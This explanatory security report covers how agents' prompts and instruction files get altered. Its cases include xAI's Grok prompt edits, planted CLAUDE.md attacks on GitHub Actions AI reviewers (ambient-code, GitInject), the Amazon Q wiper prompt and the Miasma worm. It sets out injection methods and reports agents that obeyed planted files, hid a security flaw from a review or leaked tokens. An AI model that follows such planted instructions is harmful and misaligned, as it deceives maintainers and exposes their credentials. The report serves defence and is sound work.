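Many observers suspected that Musk was involved. The February line protected his reputation, and Platformer notes that he often posts claims about violence against white South Africans. Babuschkin denied that Musk had any part in the February change, and xAI's statement in May did not address whether he was involved. VentureBeat considered three explanations, a political stunt, a protest by an unhappy employee and a failed experiment, but found no evidence that favored any of them.

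The owner of a company doesn't need to evade its code review, because he can tell people to approve what he wants. This is some reason to doubt Musk's involvement, but it isn't conclusive. Sending a change through review involves more people and leaves a record, so a powerful person might still prefer to have someone skip it. An employee might also make a change without being told to, because they guess it would please the owner.

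xAI's May account is also consistent with a compromised insider. Attackers could have used an employee's password to change the prompt, and xAI's description of the change as unauthorised would still be true. No public evidence favours this explanation over the others, but xAI has not published the logs that would rule it out.

### Which control would have stopped each change

The answer depends on how the change got through, and xAI disclosed little about that. The following table sets out the main possibilities.

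| How the change got through | What would have stopped it | Fits which incident |
|---|---|---|
| One employee could publish a prompt change alone | Approval by a second person | February |
| A reviewer overlooked one line in a large update | A separate pull request for the prompt, with a code owner who reads every line | February |
| An administrator used an exemption from review | Applying the rule to administrators as well | May |
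| Someone edited the live prompt and left the repository alone | Removing people's write access to the live copy | May |
| An attacker used a stolen account | Approval from a second account, if the stolen one could not bypass the rule | May |
| A superior told staff to skip the review | None of the above | Either |

Some form of branch protection would probably have been enough to stop the February change. If Babuschkin's account is accurate, the employee wasn't trying to hide anything and might well have accepted a colleague's objection. The line was short and named the company's owner, so it would have been hard to miss for a reviewer who saw it by itself.

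The May change is harder to assess because xAI already had a review process, which someone circumvented. That review may have been only a convention that staff were expected to follow, or it may have been a technical rule with an exception. xAI's promise of "additional checks and measures" could mean closing an administrators' bypass, locking the live copy of the prompt, or something else. Outsiders cannot judge whether the measures address the fault without knowing what it was.

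In February, xAI learned that one person could get a politically loaded line into the live prompt, and it removed the line. Just over 80 days later, somebody did something similar. Any changes xAI made in between still left a way around review. Gardner and colleagues devote separate chapters to monitoring privileged users, separating duties and controlling changes to systems. An agent needs all three if staff can edit its live prompt outside the repository.

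### Hidden instructions that serve the insider

The February line had an obvious beneficiary. An insider could also write instructions that serve themselves and try to keep them secret, for example by telling a purchasing agent to favour a friend's company.

Researchers have studied a version of this in which the insider trains the bias into the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a secret loyalty as leading a model to covertly advance a particular actor's interests while appearing to work normally. The paper places such loyalties on a spectrum that starts with a backdoor set off by a fixed trigger, and the behaviour counts as more of a loyalty the wider the range of circumstances in which it appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established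 how feasible such tampering is in practice.

An insider can attempt the same thing in a prompt with far less effort than in training. The report raises the question of whether it is feasible through training, but there is little doubt that an insider can change a prompt, since xAI's staff or someone using their access changed a live one twice. The change is harder to hide, though. Anyone who can open the file can read the instruction, and restoring the previous version removes it, so it lasts only until someone who would object reads the file.

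By that measure, both Grok changes were clumsy. The February line was readable, and the May instruction affected answers on all sorts of topics. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have mistaken them for the model's ordinary opinion. Platformer expects later interventions to be subtler. Security Today cites research that found insider incidents take an average of 81 days to contain. The May episode lasted only a few hours, but the research covers many kinds of insider incidents.

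Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often insiders change prompts. Gardner and colleagues use a collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents, but it includes only those in which a court convicted the person or found them liable. If a company quietly reverted a prompt and disciplined an employee, the incident would not appear in it. Public reports from 2026 do not supply the missing cases. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* describes an engineer facing federal charges over an alleged plan to make secret recordings at OpenAI's headquarters, which did not involve changing a deployed agent.

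### Insiders who outrank the reviewers

Suppose the chief executive of the company with 40 developers has no account in the repository. She owns shares in a firm that sells a database service, and she tells Eli to add a line to `AGENTS.md` recommending that service for every new project. Eli opens a pull request. Dana, a code owner, knows the chief executive asked for the change and approves it.

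The chief executive is not one of the 40 people with write access, and she belongs to none of the 130 pairs who can change the file together. She is still an effective writer, even though every rule has worked as designed, because she can order the change. Separation of duties relies on the second person being free to refuse, but Dana and Eli both depend on her for their jobs. Requiring more approvals would make the order riskier for her, since any approver might object or tell someone, but she could still give it.

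An insider who changes a deployed agent's prompt may not count as an insider threat. CISA's definition concerns harm to the organisation, so it may not apply if the company profits from the change and only its customers lose. If the insider has the authority to set the rules, she may not have broken any.

xAI provides real evidence of an owner's influence. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered with misinformation and disinformation. Musk disliked this and said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Nobody called this an unauthorised modification.

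The New York Times tested how xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt affected its political answers. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the result as a series of changes that favoured conservative positions, some of them made directly after Musk had complained. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July 2025, while about a third had moved to the left.

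The timing does not prove that Musk ordered each edit, and Fortune (2025) found it unclear whether he was behind a prompt change that July. The answers that moved left suggest that whoever wrote the prompts had only rough control over their effect. But an owner who publicly promises to fix an answer overnight evidently expects his staff to make the change, and code review is unlikely to stop them.

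Something similar followed the February incident. In April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead called the question inconclusive. The Decoder thought the change was intentional because it was consistent across two models and several phrasings of the question. If so, xAI had removed an employee's unapproved line from the prompt and then produced a milder form of the same result itself. It is unknown whether xAI did so through the prompt or through training.

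A company can make such orders more visible by keeping executives out of the administrator group and requiring every exception to go through a pull request that names whoever asked for it. Dana could then approve the database recommendation only if the request named the chief executive, who might drop the idea as a result. The chief executive could also abolish the requirement. Security Today reports that CISA recommends a governance group with members from security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams, but in most companies all of those people ultimately report to the chief executive.

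Only people whose positions don't depend on the insider can hold her to a rule against her will. An independent board can do this, as can a court or a large customer whose contract forbids undisclosed changes. Publishing the prompt gives these people information they can act on, but it doesn't give them the power to block a change.

Investors could also apply pressure, though they may not want to. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), SpaceX's planned stock-market listing depended partly on "investor servility to Musk".

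## How can an outsider's unmerged pull request change what an agent loads?

Some projects run agents on pull requests that nobody has accepted yet. If an agent loads its configuration from the pull request instead of the default branch, an outsider can change what it loads before anyone accepts the changes.

Suppose Ana and Ben set up an automated reviewer for `shop`. Whenever someone opens a pull request, GitHub Actions starts a job on a temporary machine called a runner. The job copies the pull request's files into a folder on the runner (a step called a checkout), starts Claude Code in that folder, and prompts it to review the changes. Claude Code then looks for instruction files, as it would on a developer's laptop.

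Chloe rewrites `CLAUDE.md` in her fork and opens a pull request. The agent loads her version and reviews her pull request under her instructions. When she corrected the README, Ben had to merge her edit before any agent loaded it. This time nobody has to approve her change first, so anyone with a GitHub account is an effective writer of the agent's configuration.

Her file affects only the runs for her pull request. Ana's and Ben's own agents keep loading the old file, unless one of them opens the pull request on their own machine. The possible harm depends on what the job can do with the project's credentials and how much Ben relies on the review when deciding whether to merge.

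### The two triggers

A workflow is a file in the repository that lists automated jobs and the events, called triggers, that start them. GitHub gives each job a token and can also give it secrets, which are stored credentials such as a model provider's API key. Two triggers start a job when someone opens a pull request, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how each handles pull requests from forks.

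| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The version in a trial merge of the pull request, which Chloe can rewrite | The version on the default branch of `shop` |
| Files a checkout copies by default | The trial merge | The default branch |
| Token | Read-only | Can have write permissions |
| Other secrets | None | Available |
| Approval of outsiders' runs | GitHub applies the project's approval policy for forks | GitHub doesn't list such approval among the protections |

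GitHub's `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` triggers are both safe if nobody changes the defaults. Chloe controls both the files and the workflow in a `pull_request` job, so GitHub gives that job almost nothing worth stealing. Projects use `pull_request_target` for chores such as labelling pull requests from forks. That job has valuable credentials, but it runs only what Ana and Ben have already accepted.

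Ana and Ben's AI reviewer needs a key for its model, but GitHub withholds that key when a fork's pull request starts a job under `pull_request`, so they switch to `pull_request_target`. The agent now starts, but the runner contains only the default branch, so they add a line that checks out Chloe's branch. This puts her files in the same job as the project's secrets.

Security researchers call the general form of this mistake a "pwn request". In ordinary pipelines, copying the files does no harm until a later step runs one of them, such as a test script. GitHub therefore advises teams to have privileged jobs treat an outsider's files only as data. That advice is hard to follow with an agent, because loading `CLAUDE.md` is enough to change what the agent does, even if no step runs any of Chloe's code.

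The same mistake is possible with other triggers. For instance, a job that starts when someone comments on a pull request can also have access to secrets and fetch a fork's files.

### What GitHub has changed since late 2025

Until December 2025, `pull_request_target` took the workflow from the pull request's target branch. An outsider could target an old branch whose workflow still had a flaw that the maintainers had fixed on the default branch. Since 8 December 2025, the workflow and the default checkout have always come from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

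The next change dealt with the line that Ana and Ben added. On 18 June 2026 GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its standard checkout step, which blocks `pull_request_target` jobs from copying in a fork's pull request. It also blocks this in jobs that start after another workflow finishes, if a pull request triggered that workflow. GitHub later extended the block to older supported versions. It had planned to do so on 16 July, but Griffiths, who writes a newsletter about GitHub, gives the date as 20 July.

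Projects that pinned the checkout step to an exact version did not get the change automatically. Pinning is standard security advice because it keeps compromised updates out, so some careful projects may still have the old behaviour. The new version also doesn't cover files that a job fetches with other commands, or jobs that a comment starts. Teams can turn off the refusal with the option `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice it.

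GitHub will also block the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless a policy explicitly allows it, according to its *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). It had first set the date for 2 November, and it scheduled two-hour trial blocks for 9 and 16 November. The default doesn't apply to private repositories or replace existing policies. GitHub (2026) introduced these policies in June to let administrators decide centrally which events and people may start workflows.

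The block should protect projects whose maintainers have forgotten about an old workflow. It will do less for projects that depend on an AI reviewer for outside contributions, because their maintainers have a reason to allow the trigger again.

### The attempt on ambient-code

On 28 February 2026, someone tried to take over a real project's reviewing agent in this way. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) traces the attempt to a GitHub account of the same name, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Between 21 February and 2 March, the account opened at least twelve pull requests against at least seven repositories, looking for workflows that would run an outsider's code.

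Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, and he is inconsistent about how many of the seven attacks succeeded. He variously says that the attacker's code ran in four or more, five, and six or more repositories. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five, but draws on his disclosure. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the industry body Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), confirms the campaign and reports that the attacker compromised several well-known projects, but it gives no count and doesn't mention an attack on an agent. The details of the attack on the agent therefore rest on Sharma, who quotes the job's logs and summary.

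The attacker targeted the repository `ambient-code/platform`, where a workflow ran Claude Code to review every pull request. The attacker's first pull request replaced 109 lines of project documentation in `CLAUDE.md` with instructions for Claude Code to add a line to the README, commit and push the change, and post a comment saying that the pull request was approved and ready to merge.

The pull request started the workflow under `pull_request_target`. Anthropic's action, which runs Claude Code in a workflow, normally checks whether the person who triggered it has write permission. The project had set an option that exempted everyone from this check, which triggered a security warning in the log. The job then checked out the fork, and the workflow's own prompt told Claude to read `CLAUDE.md` as the project's master instructions.

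Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the file's instructions and opened its review by warning that the file contained an attack on AI reviewers. The attacker then sent a second pull request with similar instructions disguised as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused again and warned the maintainers not to merge. The project later disabled the workflow.

Sharma calls Claude's refusal the only defence that worked in the campaign, but he also describes a tool allowlist that the attack never tested. The allowlist named the only commands the agent could run, and its four entries covered viewing pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. If Claude had obeyed the attacker's instructions, the harness should have blocked the edit to the README and the push. Claude could still have posted a comment falsely saying that the pull request was approved. Branch protection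 doesn't count a comment as an approval, but a busy maintainer might have believed it.

Sharma compared the workflow with Anthropic's documentation as it stood in March 2026 and found four departures from it.

| Setting | ambient-code | Anthropic's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `pull_request_target` | `pull_request` in every example |
| Token's permission on the repository's files | Write | Read |
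| Who could start the agent | Any GitHub user | No example opens it to everyone, and the security page calls doing so a significant risk |
| Files on the runner | The fork's branch | Does not recommend checking out a fork's code |

Correcting the first, third or fourth of these alone would have kept any running agent from loading the attacker's file. With the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub would have withheld the credential that Claude Code needed to start. The check for write permission would have ended the run, and checking out the default branch would have given the agent the project's own `CLAUDE.md`. With a read-only token, the agent could still have loaded the attacker's file but could not have pushed a commit.

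In its review, Claude recommended making maintainers code owners of `CLAUDE.md`. This would help stop someone from merging the file, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack that had just happened, because the agent had loaded the file without a merge.

### How often agents obey a planted file

The attacker first asked for obvious vandalism, but a planted file can contain a request that is much easier to mistake for a project rule. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested this with live workflows. Their software creates a temporary repository, installs a real workflow in it, opens a malicious pull request or issue, records what the agent does, and then deletes the repository. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around the coding agents Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and ran each one five times.

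One attack added a security module with a flaw that could help an intruder guess a secret token. The same pull request contained a `CLAUDE.md` telling Claude, the reviewer, that another team checked that kind of code. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the researchers submitted the module without the instruction file. Another attack used the instruction file to make the agent reveal the job's token in a public comment.

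The researchers also put such instructions in the description of a pull request or issue, where the agent reads them as part of its task. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model by each route.

| Model | In a description | In an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
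| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed the instructions in both planted files, though six refused everything in the descriptions. Isbarov and colleagues attribute the difference to trust, since the harness presents the file as the project operator's instructions. Message role alone can't explain this for Claude, because Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message. The wording around the file probably matters too, since Anthropic's action told the model to "always read and follow" it.

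The sample is small, with two planted files per model. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6%, and five failures with a rate as high as 43.4%. The results didn't depend on exact wording, though. When the researchers had a model paraphrase two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times each, every version in an instruction file worked and every version in a description failed. Two attacks on Claude Code also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a service for sharing models, so the problem isn't specific to GitHub.

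The study did not include Sonnet 4.6, the model that refused at ambient-code. Sonnet 4.6 may resist planted files better than Sonnet 4.5, or it may have refused because the requests looked suspicious, whereas a real project might include a line assigning some code to another team. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study resisted both files, but the newest Gemini model followed both, so maintainers can't rely on a model upgrade to solve the problem.

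Isbarov and colleagues argue that the `pull_request` trigger doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the attacker can steer an agent that already has privileges without running any code. An attack from a fork works only if the agent can reach its model without a repository secret. An insider with write access can avoid this restriction, since GitHub's limits on secrets apply to pull requests from forks. One of the 31 ordinary developers in the company of 40 could change `CLAUDE.md` on a new branch and have the automated reviewer load it.

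Simulated tests missed most of the attacks that worked in real workflows. The researchers tried the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task in live runs and in three existing test suites that only simulate an agent's tools. Fourteen worked in the live runs. The best of the three simulators missed ten of these, and the other two missed all fourteen. Another test overstated the risk from outsiders. An attack on a workflow that repairs failing tests worked five times from the repository owner's account, but from a fork the job never started because GitHub left empty a field that the workflow checked first.

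### What the official actions do by default

Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. Many of these may be safe, because the count includes workflows that outsiders cannot trigger.

In the versions tested, all three tools took their instruction files from the code checked out on the runner. Codex loaded `AGENTS.md`, Gemini CLI loaded `GEMINI.md`, and Anthropic's action directed Claude to `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic's action included a check for write permission, which ambient-code had switched off. Google's example workflow kept the job's token out of the checked-out files, whereas the Codex workflow left it where the agent could read it. The researchers changed the trigger in Google's example from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so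 that the agent would have its key when a pull request came from a fork.

The researchers reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing them, and any of the four may have changed these defaults since.

### Which defences worked

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how much each defence interfered with ordinary reviews. They ran nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary review tasks, and counted how many of each succeeded.

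| Defence | Attacks that worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the job's token out of the copied files | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Delete all Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| The three defences above together | 2 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four defences together | 0 | 3 |
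| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The one-line setting `persist-credentials: false` keeps the token out of the copied files and had no downside in these tests. Restricting tools stopped the tested credential thefts, but it could not stop an attack that aimed only to produce a misleading review, because the agent can leave something out without using a tool. Similarly, an agent without merge rights (last row) can't merge a malicious change itself, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims, which included misleading the reviewer.

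One of the nine attacks ran up the project's bill. A pull request with the longest description GitHub allows cost the owner $1.11 if the agent complied and $0.32 if it refused. Only the filter on pull request authors stopped this attack, because it kept the agent from starting. The filter also denied outsiders an automated review, and in a public project their pull requests may be the ones that most need it.

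### Loading the configuration from the base branch

A project can review outsiders' work without letting their files instruct the agent by loading the agent's configuration from the base branch, the branch that the pull request would change. With `pull_request_target`, a default checkout already supplies the accepted files from the default branch. The agent can then read Chloe's proposal as a diff, a list of the lines she added and removed. The allowlist at ambient-code included a command for fetching the diff, so the workflow may not have needed a copy of the fork.

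A diff is less useful when the reviewer has to follow a changed function through many files, so Ana and Ben might want Chloe's complete files on the runner. Before the agent starts, the job then has to replace every configuration file in her copy with the accepted version and delete any she added. Putting her copy in a subfolder is not enough for Claude Code, which also loads instruction files from subfolders when it reads something there.

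The job can easily miss a file. The `CLAUDE.md` in `shop` imports the README, so if the job restores only `CLAUDE.md`, the agent will still load Chloe's README as part of its instructions. The list of files also grows as the tools develop. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini CLI can load custom commands from repository files in another format, and that Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in code. They did not test either as an attack route, but deleting Markdown files would not remove them.

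An agent that reads its instructions from the base branch reviews even a good change to them under the old rules, so the maintainers can't see how the new rules work until they merge them or try them elsewhere. Chloe can also still write instructions to the agent in a code comment or in her pull request description, though most of the tested models refused those placed in descriptions.

### Approval before the agent starts

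Robinson recommends that a maintainer approve each outsider's workflow run before it starts. In `shop`, Ana or Ben would look at Chloe's pull request, see that it changes `CLAUDE.md`, and decline to start the agent. If they approve without looking, the attack still works. Approval also makes every contributor wait and takes up some of the maintainers' time, which an automated reviewer is supposed to save.

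Ana and Ben would have to check that approval applies to the trigger they use. Cloud Posse's *Security Update* warns that `pull_request_target` has a different security boundary, and recommends using it for little more than labelling unless everything the job runs comes from a trusted, protected branch.

Since July 2026, GitHub has also held some Actions runs it considers suspicious in public repositories until someone with write access approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). GitHub introduced the measure because attackers had used stolen accounts to push malicious workflow files, and it hasn't disclosed how it chooses which runs to hold. An instruction file written in plain English may not trigger a hold.

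### Read-only tokens and separate jobs

A read-only token prevents a misled agent from changing the repository. According to SonarSource, GitHub made read-only the default in 2023, so organisations and repositories older than that need checking. A read-only token also stops the agent from posting its review, so many projects grant permission to comment but not to change files. It doesn't protect the model key, which is a separate credential, or prevent a misleading review.

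A project can keep the comments without giving the agent write permission by splitting the work between jobs. GitHub (2020) introduced the `workflow_run` trigger for this purpose. It starts a second workflow after the first finishes. The first workflow handles the fork's files under `pull_request`, without secrets. The second comes from the default branch, has a write token, and posts the results.

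An AI reviewer doesn't fit this two-part design well, because the agent must read the outsider's text and also needs a secret to reach its model. Ana and Ben could use three jobs instead. The first saves Chloe's diff to a file. The second runs the agent on that file with the model key, the accepted configuration and a read-only token. The third, which has permission to comment, runs no model and only posts the text it receives.

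Each extra job gives two volunteers more to maintain and get right. GitHub warns that the second workflow must treat files from the first as untrusted, since a fork can control their contents. The agent also needs restricted tools, or Chloe's text might get it to print the model key in its review, which the third job would then publish. Even if all this works, the third job will post the review even when it is misleading, so Ben still has to read the changes before he merges them.

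## Which automated processes can change the configuration?

In Ana and Ben's three-job reviewer, only the last job can write to GitHub, and it can only post comments. Many other automated processes have credentials that let them change files or publish releases. An attacker who steals such a credential, or gets the process that holds it to make a change, can alter an agent's configuration without write permission of their own.

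### Programs that write, and the credentials they use

| Program | How it can change what an agent loads | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| CI job | Commits files, such as regenerated documentation that `CLAUDE.md` imports | The job's token, and any secrets the workflow passes to it |
| Release pipeline | Packages the repository's files, including any prompts in the product, and sends them to users | A token for publishing, often with one for the repository |
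| Dependency-update bot | Proposes new version numbers, including those of MCP servers | The bot's own token |
| Installed app | Commits files or opens pull requests | A token with the permissions an administrator accepted at installation |
| Framework or development tool | Writes a block into `AGENTS.md` on a developer's machine | None, because the developer commits the result |
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Edits files and commits them | Usually the developer's own |
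| Coding agent on a server | Opens a pull request | Its own token |

According to Microsoft, the machine that runs a workflow, called a runner, may receive the job's GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services. Anyone who takes over a runner with these credentials may be able to change the repository and publish a release.

GitHub limits who can use the credential of its own server-based agent, Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent). Since August 2025, Copilot has acted on a pull request comment only if someone with write access mentions it by name, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). When Copilot pushes a change, GitHub treats it like an outside contributor and holds back the project's workflows until a person approves them. Administrators can turn off this approval step to get test results sooner, according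 to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). A changed workflow file can then run before anyone inspects it, possibly with access to secrets.

### How often agents edit agent files

The commit history of public projects gives a rough idea of how much configuration agents write. In his October 2026 census, Zarzycki counted a commit as AI-marked if its message or author's email address carried a coding agent's signature, usually a trailer (a line at the end of the message that names the agent as co-author). Of the 106,279 commits that changed `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, 24.5% were AI-marked. AI-marked commits created 17.7% of the instruction sets, and 36.4% of the sets had an AI-marked edit after creation.

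These figures measure how often agents helped with a commit, not whose permissions the commit used. If Claude Code edits `CLAUDE.md` on Dana's laptop and adds a trailer to the commit message, GitHub still receives the push from Dana's account and applies her permissions, so Dana is the principal. If she doesn't read the edit, the agent has changed its own future instructions without anyone checking them.

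The markers miss some AI-written commits because some tools don't add a trailer by default. Among adopters with any AI-marked commit in their latest 100, 88.0% had a Claude marker, which probably reflects Claude Code's default settings as much as its popularity. Some projects also forbid the trailer. Of the repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI, while only 59 repositories require it. The true share of commits with AI involvement is therefore probably higher than 24.5%. However, a marker applies to the whole commit, so a person may have written the line in `AGENTS.md` while the agent wrote only the code committed with it.

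Ordinary software also writes into these files. Zarzycki found blocks inserted by a framework or tool in 93 instruction sets, or 1.6%. In 44 of them, the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, had inserted a block warning the model that Next.js may work differently from the version in the model's training data. Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the beads issue tracker add similar blocks. This advice may well be useful, but Next.js maintainers have in effect written instructions for agents in projects where they have no permissions. The only check is that the developer who commits the file, or whoever reviews the commit, may notice the new block.

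AI involvement appears to be more common in plugins, which are installable packages of skills, hooks, MCP server declarations and other agent configuration. In *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues studied 1,926 repositories that publish plugins for Claude Code and have at least 10 stars. They checked the trailers, email addresses and author names of 77,773 commits that changed plugin files, and found signs of a coding agent in 35.5%. Claude alone accounted for 34.9%. People who build plugins for Claude Code are especially likely to use Claude, so the result may not apply to other configuration. The search would also miss the same kinds of AI involvement as Zarzycki's.

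The labels on these commits can also mislead reviewers. Many developers start a commit message with a word for the type of change, such as "fix" or "docs". When Hereiz and colleagues read 50 plugin commits labeled "docs", they found that 37 had changed instructions that the agent reads, and the other 13 had changed documentation for people. They then had a language model reclassify all 8,007 such commits by what each one changed, and it classified only 16% as documentation for people. A team that lets a bot merge documentation changes without review could therefore also let through new agent instructions.

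### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

In July 2025 an attacker used a build service's credential to put hostile instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that Amazon distributes as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's source code is in a public repository, and users had installed it more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

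Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, explained the attack in two security bulletins. The repository used CodeBuild, AWS's continuous integration service, which needs a repository credential to fetch the code and set up automatic builds. A build runs code from the pull request on a machine that has this credential in memory. AWS (2025) found that the attacker had used this weakness to extract the access tokens for the repository and for that of another AWS product.

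According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token was "inappropriately scoped", which let the attacker commit malicious code directly to the repository. The release process then automatically included that commit in version 1.84.0. SC Media reports that this version was released on 17 July and that the added prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

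The malicious code reached customers but did not run, because it contained a syntax error. AWS inspected the code and concluded it had changed nothing in customers' environments. The company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. It also told customers to remove any remaining copies of 1.84.0, including modified ones, because they still contained the code.

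According to SC Media, a person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they submitted a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS acknowledges that the token had too much access but doesn't describe it as an administrator's. The two accounts are compatible if the token had administrator rights, but AWS hasn't published the token's exact scope.

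The attacker and AWS also give different accounts of why the code failed. The attacker claimed to have made it defective on purpose, as a warning about AWS's security, while AWS reports the syntax error without saying whether it was deliberate. In either case, no AWS control stopped the release, and customers avoided harm because the attacker's code was faulty. AWS's account also changed. Its statement on 23 July said that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved modification, while the bulletin, as updated two days later, says that the malicious code went out with the extension.

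Several controls could have stopped the attack:

| Step in the attack | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| CodeBuild built an outsider's pull request automatically | Building pull requests only from trusted users |
| The stolen token could commit to the repository | A token without write permission on files |
| The commit reached the code used for releases | Required approval that applied to the token too |
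| The release process picked up the commit automatically | A person checking what had changed before publishing |

AWS now strongly advises customers against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors. It has made CodeBuild's memory harder to read in some configurations, but warns that code in a build can still access everything the build environment can. Public projects that want to keep building outsiders' pull requests can instead run GitHub Actions on CodeBuild machines, which AWS says the flaw doesn't affect. AWS also recommends removing write permission from build credentials unless absolutely necessary.

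### Getting an agent to reveal a credential

The Amazon Q attacker had to get code to run in a build. When a pipeline contains an agent, an outsider may be able to access its credentials using only text. In June 2026, Microsoft described such a flaw in Anthropic's action for Claude Code.

Anthropic's action already removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran shell commands when people without write access could start the agent. But the agent's tool for reading files ran outside that protected environment. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers gave the agent instructions that an outsider could place in an issue or comment. The agent read the project's key for Anthropic's models and printed it in an altered form that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not detect. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version that blocks the agent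 from reading the files involved.

A thief with a model key can use the project's Anthropic account but would need a repository token to edit the repository. Microsoft notes that the flaw could also have exposed other credentials available to the runner, and these may include a job's GitHub token. If that token had write permission, the thief could commit a new hook to any branch the repository's rules allowed the token to change. Microsoft did not demonstrate this step, but the Amazon Q attacker did much the same with a token obtained another way.

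An outsider can sometimes get the agent to make the change for them, without stealing anything. Microsoft found a workflow in which a bot responded to each new issue and had tools to search the repository, read files and open pull requests. Someone filed an issue that looked like a feature request but contained step-by-step instructions for adding hidden malicious content to a documentation page. The bot followed them and opened a pull request. The repository was a copy of a large open-source project, and Microsoft believes the person was using it to test attacks. A maintainer or an automated merge would still have had to accept the pull request. But someone could have used a similar issue to request a change to `AGENTS.md`, and a reviewer might be less suspicious of a proposal from the project's own bot than of one from a stranger.

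Microsoft recommends what it calls the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow's agent should never be able to do all three of the following:

- process text from untrusted people
- reach secrets or sensitive systems through its tools
- change something or communicate with the outside world through its tools

A bot that answers strangers' issues could therefore keep its pull-request tool if none of its tools could reach a secret. The harness may still need a model key, but the agent's tools must not be able to read it. The flaw in Claude Code's action broke this condition even though the project's maintainers had done nothing wrong.

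Microsoft also advises teams to use a separate key for each workflow and environment, and to give each key only the permissions it needs. That way, someone who steals a credential from the automated reviewer can't use it to publish a release.

### Miasma, June 2026

The Miasma worm, malware that spreads by copying itself, stole credentials from developers and pipelines. It used them to plant agent configuration in the repositories those credentials gave it access to.

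An early wave of the Miasma malware went through Red Hat, a software company. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* reports, citing the security firm Cloudsmith, that the attackers compromised an employee's GitHub account and pushed unreviewed commits, which added a workflow that requested tokens for publishing packages. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 malicious packages in more than 90 versions on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The packages had genuine signatures because Red Hat's own pipeline had published them. Checking a signature could confirm which pipeline a package came from, but not whether a person had approved its contents.

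When someone installed one of these packages, the malware searched the developer's machine or the CI runner for credentials, including GitHub tokens. It could then use a stolen token to write to other repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, an analysis by a security company, traces one example. On 3 June the same commit appeared in five repositories of a single maintainer within 49 seconds. It looked like a routine dependency update from GitHub's automation, but it changed no dependencies. Instead it added a malicious program and several ways to start it:

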